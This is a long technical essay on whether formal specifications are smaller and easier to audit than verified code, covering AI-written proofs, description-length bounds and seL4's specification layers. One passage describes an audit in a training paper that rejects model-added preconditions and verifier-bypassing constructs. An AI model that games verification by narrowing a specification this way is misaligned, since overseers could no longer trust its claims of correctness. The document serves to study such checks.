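# Are Specifications Smaller and Easier to Audit than the Code They Govern?

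## The claim that people need only review the specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what a written specification requires. Researchers have practised it since the early 1970s, mostly on small and critical pieces of software, because a single proof could take years of expert work. Language models can now write much of the code and a growing share of the proofs. Several computer scientists therefore argue that if a machine has checked that the code meets its specification, a person can read the specification and does not need to read the code. How much work that saves depends on how long specifications are compared with the code they govern, and on how hard they are to check.

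### Specifications, implementations and proofs

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. The implementation is the program that runs. Sorting a list of numbers is the usual example. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne observes that "sorted" is too vague a word to prove anything about until somebody makes it precise. For an input list xs and an output list ys, two conditions do the job:

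- Order: for all positions i < j, ys[i] ≤ ys[j].
- Rearrangement: every value occurs in ys exactly as often as it occurs in xs.

Neither condition mentions a method. A five-line insertion sort meets them, and so does a heavily tuned parallel sort of several hundred lines.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the second, a program that returns the empty list for every input meets the specification, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. A weaker second condition, that the same values occur in both lists, would also allow a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The proofs that these programs meet their specifications would be valid, even though the programs are useless. *claimcheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing formal specifications with English requirements, attributes the problem to the verifier having access only to the specification and not to the requirement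 it was written from. In the paper's sample of programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, every item that the researchers labelled defective still passed verification.

A proof, in this setting, is a chain of logical steps from a formal definition of the programming language to the conclusion that the implementation meets the specification. People or machines write these proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the proof checker or kernel, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, whether an expert or a language model wrote it.

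The proof establishes refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. If S is the set of input-output pairs that the specification permits and I is the set that the program can produce, then I is a subset of S. The specification can leave some choices to the implementation. For example, if it requires a list of people in order of age, the program can put two people of the same age in either order. A full correctness theorem must also state that the program terminates, because a program that never finishes produces no pairs and so refines any specification. Refinements can also be chained. If C code refines a detailed design, and the design refines an abstract specification, then the code refines the abstract specification and a reader can skip the design. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, which *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*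 gives as its example of refinement, connects C code to a specification in this way.

### What a person must read and what the checker handles

A verified program comes with far more formal text than its specification. Proving insertion sort correct, for example, requires a loop invariant, which is a fact that holds on every pass. Here the invariant is that after k rounds, the first k elements are in order and are a rearrangement of the first k elements of the input. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, reports from work on an Ethereum smart contract that users must supply an invariant for each loop whose number of rounds is not fixed in advance, and that non-experts find invariants hard to write. Invariants and other hints written inside the code to help the proof are called annotations. Annotations and intermediate lemmas can be very long,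 but nobody has to audit them, because a false or overly weak invariant makes the proof fail and cannot make a wrong program pass.

The top-level specification has no such protection. It consists of the final theorem and the definitions it uses, and the checker does not catch errors in them.

In Isabelle the theorem usually stands apart from the code, as Wayne explains, while Dafny and SPARK put specification and annotation side by side in the program text, so the reader has to tell them apart. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains language models to write verified programs, has a workable rule for this. Its automatic audit lets the model add assertions inside the body of a routine, which help with the proof, but rejects any added precondition, because that narrows the problem. For example, if a sorting program can assume its input is already in order,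 it can return the input unchanged and still count as correct. The audit also rejects constructs that make the verifier accept a step without proof.

Difficulties with the proof can still affect the specification. Bugrara could not quickly work out the longest byte array that the contract could handle, so the specification has an arbitrary limit of 2¹⁶ bytes, and the theorem does not cover longer arrays. An auditor has to notice the limit and decide whether it matters.

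### The argument and its advocates

The case for moving human review to the specification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proof checker is reliable, so an accepted proof means that the implementation refines the specification.
2. The specification is shorter than the implementation.
3. A shorter text is easier to audit.
4. Human review can therefore move from the implementation to the specification.

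Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) is the best-known recent statement of this claim. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and expects programmers to stop looking at generated code much as they stopped looking at the machine code that compilers produce. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), De Moura, a developer of Lean, wants to trust only a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough to audit completely. In Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, the human also writes the specification, and the machine supplies the code and the proof. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the boldest figures, comparing a 25-line specification with the labour of auditing 5,000 lines of generated Rust or C++, though as an illustration rather than a measurement of one system.

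*Intent Formalization* (2026) starts from the observation that many developers already accept generated code with little or no review. These developers would otherwise read nothing, so a specification could be worth having even if it were no easier to read than the code.

Of the premises, the first is in the best shape, at least for proof assistants with a small kernel. It is weaker for other tools. Bugrara notes that a prover may consist of hundreds of thousands of lines, and that most such systems answer only yes or no, with no proof for a smaller program to check. (Assumptions about compilers and hardware are a further matter.)

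The advocates say little in support of the second premise. Kleppmann cites seL4's 8,700 lines of C against 200,000 lines of Isabelle, but that comparison measures the size of the proof. The essay's remark that specifications are far quicker to write than proofs also doesn't compare specifications with code. De Moura comes closer by comparing specifications with optimised implementations, but only in terms of writing them, not checking them. De Moura also recommends using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The specification is then itself code, and is smaller than the fast program only by whatever the optimisation added.

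### Size, difficulty and completeness

The third premise conflates size, difficulty of reading and completeness, which can vary separately. Size is the amount of text, difficulty of reading is the skill and time that each line requires, and completeness is the extent to which the specification rules out programs that its users would reject. The defective sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order, is shorter and easier to read than the correct one, but it is worse because it is less complete. To find the fault, a reader has to notice that a line is missing, which is not particularly easier in a short text.

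De Moura's main example has the same feature. An AI agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved a theorem, stated in three lines, that compressing any data under one gibibyte at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit is a by-product of the proof, like Bugrara's. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or to be in a format that other zlib software can read, so it would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. De Moura reports that the Lean version passed the library's existing tests, but a sceptic would have to rely on those tests or read the code to check that the format is right.

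Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, applied the idea to a small AI-written simulation of bank transfers, deliberately leaving the code unread. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines of Python, while the central invariant, that the total of all balances never changes, stayed the same. This supports the second premise less strongly than it appears to, because the invariant stayed short only by leaving out scheduling. A bank that never carried out a transfer would satisfy it. Farchi also acknowledges that no one proved that the code refines the specification. An AI-written formal version of the interface omitted the requirement that the paying account belong to the stated payer, which the conservation proof could not reveal and a human reviewer caught. The printed lemma arguably has another gap, since it assigns two conflicting balances to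 an account that pays itself and includes no condition to exclude that case.

A specification's completeness can at least be tested systematically. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked solutions, an adversary tries to write a program that verifies but that a reader of the issue would call wrong. The empty-list program is a successful attack of this kind. The benchmark separately checks faithfulness, which is whether the specification agrees with what the issue asked for.

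*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to turn informal problem descriptions into formal specifications, provides some evidence on how hard specifications are to read. Of 14 specification errors in its test set, human review alone found nine, review and proof attempts both found three, and proof attempts alone found two that had already passed review. In the nine cases that only review found, a machine had already proved a theorem against the wrong statement. So people catch errors that proof cannot, but they also miss some in specifications they have read.

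### Doubts, from 1979 to 2026

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification would fail, chiefly because nobody would read the long and tedious proofs. Software now checks such proofs, and verified kernels and compilers exist. Their objections about specifications have held up better. They argued that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, somebody must make an informal step between them. Verification cannot remove that step and only moves it to when the specification is written. They also thought a proof was worth having only if the specification and program had independent origins, whereas working engineers revise each in light of the other. Farchi's formal interfaces, which an AI system wrote after the code, are a recent example of specifications that lack this independence.

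Their claim about size directly contradicts the second premise. They wrote that algorithms have concise and stable specifications, but that those of real systems are "immense, frequently of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves". The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. By their own account, however, nobody had yet verified a working system, so they had no formal specifications of such systems to measure. Their claim is best read as a conjecture based on the bulky documents that accompanied production software. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton still worried that a long and complex statement may fail to capture what its author meant to prove, and asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

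Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most software has no coherent specification to review. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about, confined to a clear boundary, widely agreed upon and stable when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit that description, but web browsers and word processors do not. Galois spent several years formalising the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. The resulting specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do, because every reader repairs malformed files in its own way.

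If Dodds is right, nearly all the available evidence has a selection effect, because the line counts come from systems that somebody managed to verify, and people verify the systems with clean specifications. A low ratio of specification to code for a microkernel would then be a poor guide to the ratio for a browser.

Other writers accept the move to specifications but ask who will read them. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, agrees with most of Kleppmann's essay but thinks it useless to review an AI-written specification without knowing the proof system well enough to find the specification's flaws, and few people do. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) predicts that specification review will become the binding constraint, and describes the work as scarce, expert and unrewarded. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software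 that AI agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK. It identifies specifications that do not match the published standard as the largest remaining risk. Kleppmann concedes that reading and writing specifications still takes expertise and careful thought.

### How to measure length

Most comparisons of specifications and code use lines of text because projects publish line counts, but lines in different languages are only roughly comparable. One line of logic can state a property of every possible input, while one line of C may only increment a counter. Conventions for layout, blank lines and comments also differ. If a library already defines "rearrangement", a sorting specification fits in a line or two; if not, the author must build the definition from smaller ones. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes its own formal specification of sorting as long and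 warns that long specifications, like long programs, have bugs.

An alternative is to count tokens, the separate words and symbols of the language, which removes the effect of layout but not the difference in density. Another is to count the definitions a reader must understand before the theorem makes sense. For sorting, these would include order, the number of times a value occurs, and rearrangement. This count better reflects the effort of an audit, but it weights a one-line definition the same as a page-long one, and it depends on whether standard library definitions are included. Because these measures are so loose, a specification may be half the length of its code because of notation, but a twentyfold difference is much harder to explain that way.

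## How short a specification can be in theory

Line counts depend heavily on notation. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot do, has a measure of length that depends on notation only slightly. For a large class of specifications, the shortest specification of a behaviour and the shortest program that produces it are almost the same length by this measure.

### Description length

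The description length of a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short description because a one-line loop prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) extends the idea from texts to functions by defining the description length of a function f as the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x.

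The choice of programming language matters little here. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so adding an interpreter for language A, written in language B, turns a program in A into a program in B. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program's length, so description length is independent of the machine up to an additive constant, as Bennett, Gacs and colleagues explain in *Thermodynamics of computation and information distance* (1993).

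### Two bounds

In this section, a specification is a formal condition on an input x and an output y. A program meets the specification if, for every x, it halts and returns a y that satisfies the condition.

The first bound comes from using a program as its own specification. Let p be any program that always halts. The condition "y is what p returns on input x" is a precise specification, and p meets it. The specification consists of p and a definition of how programs in p's language run, which is the same for every p. The shortest specification of a behaviour is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest program for it. A specification of this kind doesn't help an auditor, who would have to read the program as part of it.

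The second bound runs the other way and needs two assumptions. A machine must be able to check the condition, which means that some procedure takes any x and y, always halts, and answers whether y is acceptable for x. Every input must also have at least one acceptable output. Given such a checking procedure, the following program meets the specification:

1. List all possible outputs in order of length, starting with the empty one.
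2. Run the check on x and each output in turn.
3. Return the first output that passes.

The program halts because an acceptable output exists and appears at some finite position in the list. Its answer is correct because the check accepted it. Apart from the check, the program is a short loop that is the same for every specification, so the shortest program that satisfies a specification is at most a constant longer than the specification itself.

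Both conditions on sorting are checkable in this sense, since a machine can compare neighbouring elements and count how often each value occurs. The resulting sorting program is correct and only a few lines longer than the specification, but it is far too slow to use. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so even a program that tried only those could take 77 years at a billion checks per second.

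A checkable specification can be twenty times shorter than the code only because the code is much longer than it has to be. The extra code is there for things the specification doesn't mention, chiefly speed, low memory use and the details of particular hardware. In cryptographic libraries, for example, elliptic-curve arithmetic has short algebraic definitions but long routines written for speed.

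### What speed, memory and guaranteed termination add

For some artificial tasks, fast programs provably have to be longer than slow ones. One such task is to print the first string of a million bits, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than a million bits prints within a billion steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs shorter than a million bits than strings of a million bits. A short program can find it by running every program shorter than a million bits for a billion steps and looking for the first string that none of them printed. But if the specification also requires the answer within a billion steps, every program that meets it has at least a million bits, by the definition of the string. A one-line time limit in a specification can therefore add any amount of code.

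For ordinary problems, nobody knows how to prove anything similar. *Does Program Size Matter?* (2014) repeats an old challenge to prove that no fast algorithm for satisfiability fits on a single sheet of paper. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm of any length exists, but even the one-page claim looks too hard to prove.

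Other results point the opposite way. Leonid Levin's universal search is a short program that runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks each answer as it appears. If any fast program for splitting numbers into prime factors exists, universal search is slower than it by at most a constant factor. *Does Program Size Matter?* therefore concludes that if factoring has a fast program, it has a short one. But the constant factor doubles with each additional bit in the length of the original fast program, reaching about 10³⁰¹ for a program of 1,000 bits.

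Hutter removes the large factor by searching through proofs as well as programs. The method looks for programs that provably meet the specification and provably finish within some time bound, and it spends most of its time running the fastest one found so far. For large inputs it takes about five times the best provable time bound, provided that the bound itself is quick to compute, and it is only a constant longer than the shortest program that provably does the job. The method replaces the large factor with a fixed delay at the start, which roughly doubles with every bit in the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, means a guaranteed delay of more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. So, as far as anyone can show, the additional code serves to make programs fast on inputs of the size that people actually have.

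Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the proof system Hutter's program searches cannot prove the program correct. Such a proof would establish that the system is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Limits on memory can add even more length than limits on time. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A pushdown automaton also has a stack, which can grow without limit. Some languages can be recognised by both kinds of machine, but the finite automaton may have to be much larger. If the pushdown automaton is deterministic, meaning that its next move is always fixed, the increase in size is at most triply exponential. If it is nondeterministic, no computable function of the pushdown automaton's size bounds the increase. *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs* (Gruber,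 Holzer and Kutrib, 2009) starts from this result, which is due to Meyer and Fischer.

Manuel Blum's *On the Size of Machines* (1967) proved a related result about languages in which every program is guaranteed to halt. The blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains it plainly. For any rate of growth, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, there is a function that can be written in the restricted language, but whose shortest program there is longer, by at least that much, than its shortest program in a language that allows infinite loops. This is because programmers using the restricted language must build the argument for termination into the code. The post gives the example of the greatest common divisor, which four equations define by repeated subtraction. The same function is painful to write in a language where recursion can only count down by one.

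Proof assistants such as Rocq place a similar restriction on functions inside their logic. A specification that states a condition on the result avoids the problem, because a condition doesn't have to run.

### Looser specifications

The second bound also holds for specifications that leave many choices open. If a loose specification allows everything a strict one does, and more, then every program that meets the strict one also meets the loose one. The shortest program for the loose specification is therefore no longer than the shortest for the strict one. For example, dropping the rearrangement condition from the specification of sorting removes a line, but it also reduces the shortest program to one that returns the empty list.

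Loosening a specification can also make it longer. Suppose a bank requires payments to appear in date order, but lets payments under one pound appear in any order except on the last day of the month. Stating this permission takes extra text, yet a program that always puts every payment in date order is still correct. The shortest program that meets a loose specification can be much shorter than the specification. The first bound does not cover such cases, since it applies only to the exact behaviour of one program.

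This helps with a dispute over whether a precise specification is simply code. Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) examines Symphony, OpenAI's system for managing AI coding agents, which the company presents as generated from an English specification. Much of that specification is a program in prose. It lists database fields, gives pseudocode for the startup routine, and defines the retry delay with a formula that would look the same in any programming language. It is one-sixth the size of the accompanying Elixir implementation. When Gonzalez asked an AI coding agent to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and, after those were fixed, made no progress on a trivial task. The size difference is therefore weak evidence that a precise specification can be shorter than its code, since this one may have been short partly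 because it was incomplete.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* objects that a specification corresponds to a set of programs, and code is only one member of that set. If someone converting miles to kilometres would be equally happy with a factor of 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, the specification doesn't need to choose one. This objection is correct, but so is much of what Gonzalez says. Even if a specification allows many programs, it cannot be much shorter than the shortest of them if a machine can check it. The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026) describes Gonzalez's argument as partly economic. On that reading, the argument concerns the work of deciding what the program should do, and changing the notation doesn't remove that work.

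### Specifications that no machine can check

The second bound fails if no machine can check the condition. This can happen when the condition contains an unbounded quantifier, a phrase such as "for every number t" with no upper limit. (A correctness theorem also begins with "for every input", but that is harmless. The trouble comes from quantifiers that remain once the input and output are fixed.)

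The standard example uses Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape and follow a finite table of rules, with one set for each of n states. The tape here has two symbols, 0 and 1, and starts with only zeros. Some machines halt and others run forever. The busy beaver number S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) lists the first values after the trivial one as S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

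The specification "return S(n)" has two parts:

- Some n-state machine halts after exactly y steps.
- For every n-state machine and every number t, if the machine halts after exactly t steps, then t ≤ y.

A machine can check the first part by running all n-state machines for y steps. The second part involves every t, so running machines for a finite time can't settle it directly. No program returns S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. To find out whether an n-state machine ever halts, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it were still running, it would never halt.

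For a single fixed n a correct program does exist, because some program prints the right number, but it has to be long. Suppose a program of k bits prints S(n). A Turing machine can write those k bits on its tape, interpret them to obtain the number, count down from it to zero and halt. Writing the bits takes at most 2k states if each bit uses two cells so that the machine can find the end. The interpreter and the countdown take a fixed number of states, b. The machine runs for more than S(n) steps, because the countdown alone takes at least that many. If 2k + b were at most n, an n-state machine would halt after more than S(n) steps, contradicting the definition of S(n). So k is greater than (n − b)/2.

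The specification needs only a fixed definition and the number n. When n is one million, writing it takes 20 binary digits, while the shortest program has nearly 500,000 bits, less a constant. The gap can be even larger, because a fast-growing formula of only a few symbols can specify n. For small n, the program is shorter than the specification. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses Coq to prove that S(5) = 47,176,870, after deciding for each of 181,385,789 machines whether it halts. A program that prints this number takes one short line, much shorter than a definition of Turing machines.

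Formal verification gains little from this exception because it requires a proof. Suppose someone has proved, in a proof assistant that proves only true statements, that a program meets a given specification. Then some program that meets the specification is at most a constant longer than it, whatever quantifiers the specification contains. This program goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that proves that some program q meets the specification, and runs q on the input. Such a proof search is the core of Hutter's method. The program consists of the specification, a proof checker and a loop. De Moura's figure of a few thousand lines for Lean's kernel gives an idea of the constant.

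The same argument shows that a fixed proof system can prove only finitely many busy beaver values. If it could prove the value of S(n), a program not much longer than n written in binary would find the proof and print the value, but for large n every program that prints S(n) is much longer. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit limit for ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. If a slightly stronger theory is consistent, ZFC cannot prove the value for 7,910 states. Others have since found smaller machines whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* page lists one with 432 states from August 2025 and a later one with 335, though not every entry has been formally verified. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether the limit already applies at 20 states.

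### Exceptions that follow no pattern

Some behaviour has no short specification in any language, checkable or not. Suppose a tax rule marks each of n products as taxable or exempt, with no pattern. There are 2ⁿ possible rules, and each needs its own text, since a text can define only one rule. There are only 2ᵐ − 1 binary texts shorter than m bits, so with 1,000 products, fewer than one rule in 1,000 has a description shorter than 990 bits. The average description length over all possible rules is at least n − 2 bits, even if the shortest texts are all used for these rules.

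This floor applies to both specifications and programs, since the argument depends only on the number of texts. The floor depends on the exceptions being independent. If all the exempt products are books, one short sentence covers them. The French railway's 3,000 pay rates in De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's example could be anywhere between these extremes. If each rate were an arbitrary four-digit number, the table would need about 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, in the specification and again in the program. A formula that generated most of the rates would shorten both. The network protocol TCP and formal models of processors are real cases near the floor, because most of their length describes required behaviour.

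### Essential and accidental complexity

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which come from what the software has to do, and accidental ones, which come from the tools and notation programmers use. He argued that much essential complexity is arbitrary, because software has to conform to institutions and other systems that nobody designed to be simple. The tax rule is a small example. Part of this distinction can be expressed mathematically using description length. The length of the shortest description of the required behaviour measures the essential part, and the rest of the code is accidental.

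Speed does not fit well into this division between essential and accidental. To web browser users, a page that takes 77 years to load is a failure, so speed is an essential requirement. But under a specification that covers only inputs and outputs, all the code written for speed counts as accidental. The length of a specification therefore depends partly on what its author chose to leave out.

Brooks also pointed out that removing all the accidental work can give a tenfold improvement only if that work was at least nine-tenths of the total. In auditing, the same arithmetic means that even a perfectly concise specification can be a tenth as long as its code only if nine-tenths of the code does things the specification doesn't describe.

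### Writing the same thing twice

Tušil's *Formal Verification Requires Writing The Same Code Twice?* uses two examples to examine a common objection to formal verification, that the specification and the program describe the same thing, so verifying a program means writing it twice. One example is a merge sort of about 30 lines in stdpp, a library for Coq. Its correctness rests on two one-line theorems, one for each of the usual conditions on sorting. The definition of "in order" comes from a standard library and has no connection with merge sort.

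The other example is a function that converts text to capitals. Its specification requires the result to have the same length as the input, and each letter of the result to be the capital of the corresponding input letter. The program loops through the letters and replaces each with its capital. The objection holds here, because the loop corresponds to "each letter" in the specification and the assignment corresponds to "be". The obvious program is fast enough without optimisation, so the code and the specification are both close to the shortest description of the behaviour.

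Tušil suggests writing the function as "apply capitalisation to every letter", using a library function that applies any given operation to every element of a list. The program is then as easy to read as a specification, so a separate specification adds little. This seems the right advice for such code, which probably makes up a large part of business software, where programs mostly copy, filter and format data.

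Writing something twice can still catch mistakes if the two versions are independent enough to differ, as Tušil's own example shows. In the published version of the capitals function, capitalisation produces a new letter according to the specification, but the program is written as if it changes the existing one. Under the specification's definition, the program calculates each capital and then discards it. Readers can easily spot this mismatch by comparing the two texts, but could easily miss it if they read only one.

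### Constants and readability

These bounds ignore constants, which can be larger than the programs themselves. The first bound includes a complete definition of a programming language, which is short compared with ten million lines of code but may be longer than a small verified library. Hutter warns that the notation hiding such constants does not distinguish 10⁴² from 1.

It is also impossible to measure how close a real specification is to the shortest possible one, because no algorithm computes the length of the shortest description. For a text, a search can find shorter and shorter programs that print it, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the shortest. Hutter observes that even this search fails for a function, because no general method decides whether two programs compute the same function. A search restricted to programs with a proof of equivalence does work, but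 it gives only an upper bound on the shortest length, just as an engineer who shortens a specification from 5,000 lines to 4,000 has shown that 5,000 was too many but not whether 400 would be enough.

The shortest specification is also often hard to read. Descriptive names, repeated definitions and worked examples help a reviewer, but minimising length would remove them. A compressed copy of a specification is shorter than the original and specifies exactly the same behaviour, but a reviewer would have to decompress it before reading it.

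## The seL4 specification beside the kernel's C code

Kleppmann's essay compares the length of the seL4 kernel's C code with the length of its proof. The second premise depends on the length of the specification, which the project has also published. In 2009 the specification was a little over half as long as the C code and almost as long as a version of the kernel written in a higher-level language.

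A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel itself mainly handles threads, address spaces, message passing, interrupts and access control. Programs hold capabilities, tokens that give them particular rights over a particular object, such as a page of memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and about 20 to prove correct.

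The kernel has only six system calls, the requests a program can make to it. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that its real interface is the sum of the interfaces of every kind of object the kernel manages. A full specification has to describe all of these interfaces.

### Four layers

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, from the least detailed to the most:

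1. The abstract specification, which people wrote by hand in Isabelle, states what every kernel operation does. It uses simple mathematical structures such as sets, lists and trees.
2. The executable specification, also in Isabelle, fixes the algorithms and data structures. A tool generated it from a prototype kernel in Haskell, a high-level programming language.
3. The C code is a fast version that programmers wrote by hand, following the Haskell.
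4. The binary is the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces from the C.

The 2009 proof linked the C code to the abstract specification, and by 2014 the team had extended it to the binary. The Haskell prototype let the designers try out programs on a simulated machine before the C code existed. It could not serve as the final kernel because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than seL4 and rely on garbage collection, which doesn't suit real-time work.

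Each layer describes the kernel as a machine that moves from one state to another. To prove refinement, the team defined which detailed states correspond to which abstract ones, then showed that whenever the detailed kernel takes a step, the abstract kernel can take one that ends in a corresponding state. Most C functions have a counterpart in both specifications, typically with a related structure, so the team could work function by function. The abstract specification is therefore structured much like a program, unlike the two conditions on sorting.

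### What the abstract layer leaves out

One of the six system calls, yield, lets a thread give up the processor. The kernel then has to choose which thread runs next. The abstract specification makes this choice in five lines of Isabelle, which amount to the following:

- Take the set of all threads that are ready to run, pick any one of them and switch to it.
- Or switch to the idle thread, which does no useful work.

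The Haskell version of the scheduler takes about 20 lines. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority. It searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, removes any thread it finds that isn't runnable, and switches to the first runnable one, or to the idle thread if there is none. The C code adds pointers, arrays and flags. For example, the function that changes a thread's priority has to move a waiting thread from one queue to another. The kernel could compute everything in the queues from the thread states, but keeping the queues is faster. The proof has to show that the queues always agree with the thread states.

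Some of the missing detail matters to users, though. The five lines don't mention priorities, and they always permit a switch to the idle thread. A kernel that always switched to the idle thread would satisfy them and never run a program. Auditors who care about scheduling have to notice that the policy is missing and look for it in a lower layer.

Elsewhere the abstract specification is very detailed. It gives the binary format of every argument, describes how the kernel reports errors, and mostly uses fixed-size machine words, such as 32-bit integers, instead of numbers of unlimited size. As a result, any kernel that refines it can run the same compiled programs. These details describe required behaviour, so changing the notation would not remove them.

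### The line counts and the effect of language

The counts that Klein and colleagues published in 2009 cover each layer above the binary, both in the language that people wrote and in Isabelle:

| Layer | Lines as written | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 (Isabelle) | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 |

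The abstract specification is 0.56 times as long as the C code and 0.86 times as long as the Haskell prototype. It is 3,800 lines shorter than the C code, but the Haskell prototype, which is still a working kernel, is already 3,000 lines shorter. So about four-fifths of the saving comes from writing a plainer program in a higher-level language, and only the remaining 800 lines come from replacing that program with a specification.

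The Isabelle counts suggest the opposite. On these figures, the specification is about one-third the size of the C code "in the same notation", as Klein and colleagues put it. Four-fifths of the reduction comes between the executable specification and the abstract one.

The two sets of figures disagree because software produced the 13,000 and 15,000 lines, while people wrote the 4,900. The Haskell more than doubled in length when the tool translated it, without gaining any content. Someone reviewing the kernel would read the C rather than its translation, so 0.56 better indicates how much reading the specification saves. The comparison with Haskell also has a weakness, because the prototype omits the C code's optimisations and its layout of data in memory. Language alone therefore accounts for less than 3,000 lines of the difference.

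A ratio of 0.86 is roughly what we would expect from the bound on checkable specifications, because the Haskell prototype is closer than the C code to the shortest program that meets the specification.

Optimising for speed can add code without adding to the abstract specification. The seL4 team later added a "fastpath", a special route through the kernel for the most common kind of message. Its 287 lines of C cut the time for a call from 1,522 processor cycles to 220 in one measurement. The abstract specification does not describe the fastpath, because it has to do exactly what the slower route does. The team proved this with an extra executable specification, which a reader of the final theorem can skip. If most of seL4 were code of this kind, its abstract specification would be much shorter relative to the code.

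### Larger kernel functions have larger specifications

A single ratio for the whole kernel could hide large differences between its parts, so Staples and colleagues (2013) compared the layers one kernel function at a time. For each function that programs can call, they took a slice of the kernel containing only the code along that function's call path, and compared its length with that of the function's specification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, summarises the method and results.

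The correlation with the C code was 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable specification, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The researchers also used the seL4 user manual to count function points, a standard way of estimating the size of software from its requirements. The correlation between function points and C code was only 0.19. The manual describes the same functions as the specification, but apparently without the detail that makes some of them long.

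The correlation of 0.92 shows that kernel functions with more C code also tend to have more specification, but it doesn't give the ratio between the two. It could be just as high if every specification were a hundredth as long as its code. The slices probably overlap, since many functions share code, and this could make the pattern look more regular than it is. The programmers also wrote the C to follow a design with corresponding functions, which encouraged a close match.

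The abstract specification of seL4, unlike the central invariant in Farchi's bank simulation, covers every operation, so it has to grow with the kernel. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces to the Haskell prototype, they had to describe them in the abstract specification too.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this looks worrying, because "large code will have large specs". They reply that people can gain confidence in a large specification by proving high-level properties about it, such as integrity and confidentiality, which take much less text to state. The reader then checks the short statement, and the proof assistant checks that the long specification satisfies it.

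### Integrity and confidentiality

In 2014 Klein and colleagues on the seL4 team wrote that it is "not enough to simply read the abstract specification" to be convinced that seL4 enforces the usual security properties. They proved these properties as theorems about the specification, and the refinement proof then established that they also hold for the C code.

The theorems use an access-control policy, a diagram of who may do what. The person who sets up a system gives every thread and object a label, and one label can cover thousands of objects. Arrows between labels stand for rights such as reading, writing, sending and receiving. A kernel state conforms to a policy if no label has more authority in that state than the policy gives it.

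Suppose that s conforms to p and that the kernel takes one step, from s to s′, on behalf of some thread. Two theorems then apply:

- Authority confinement: s′ also conforms to p, so no label has gained authority beyond the policy.
- Integrity: every difference between s and s′ is a change that p allows that thread to make.

Because s′ still conforms to p, the same argument covers the next step, and so on for a run of any length.

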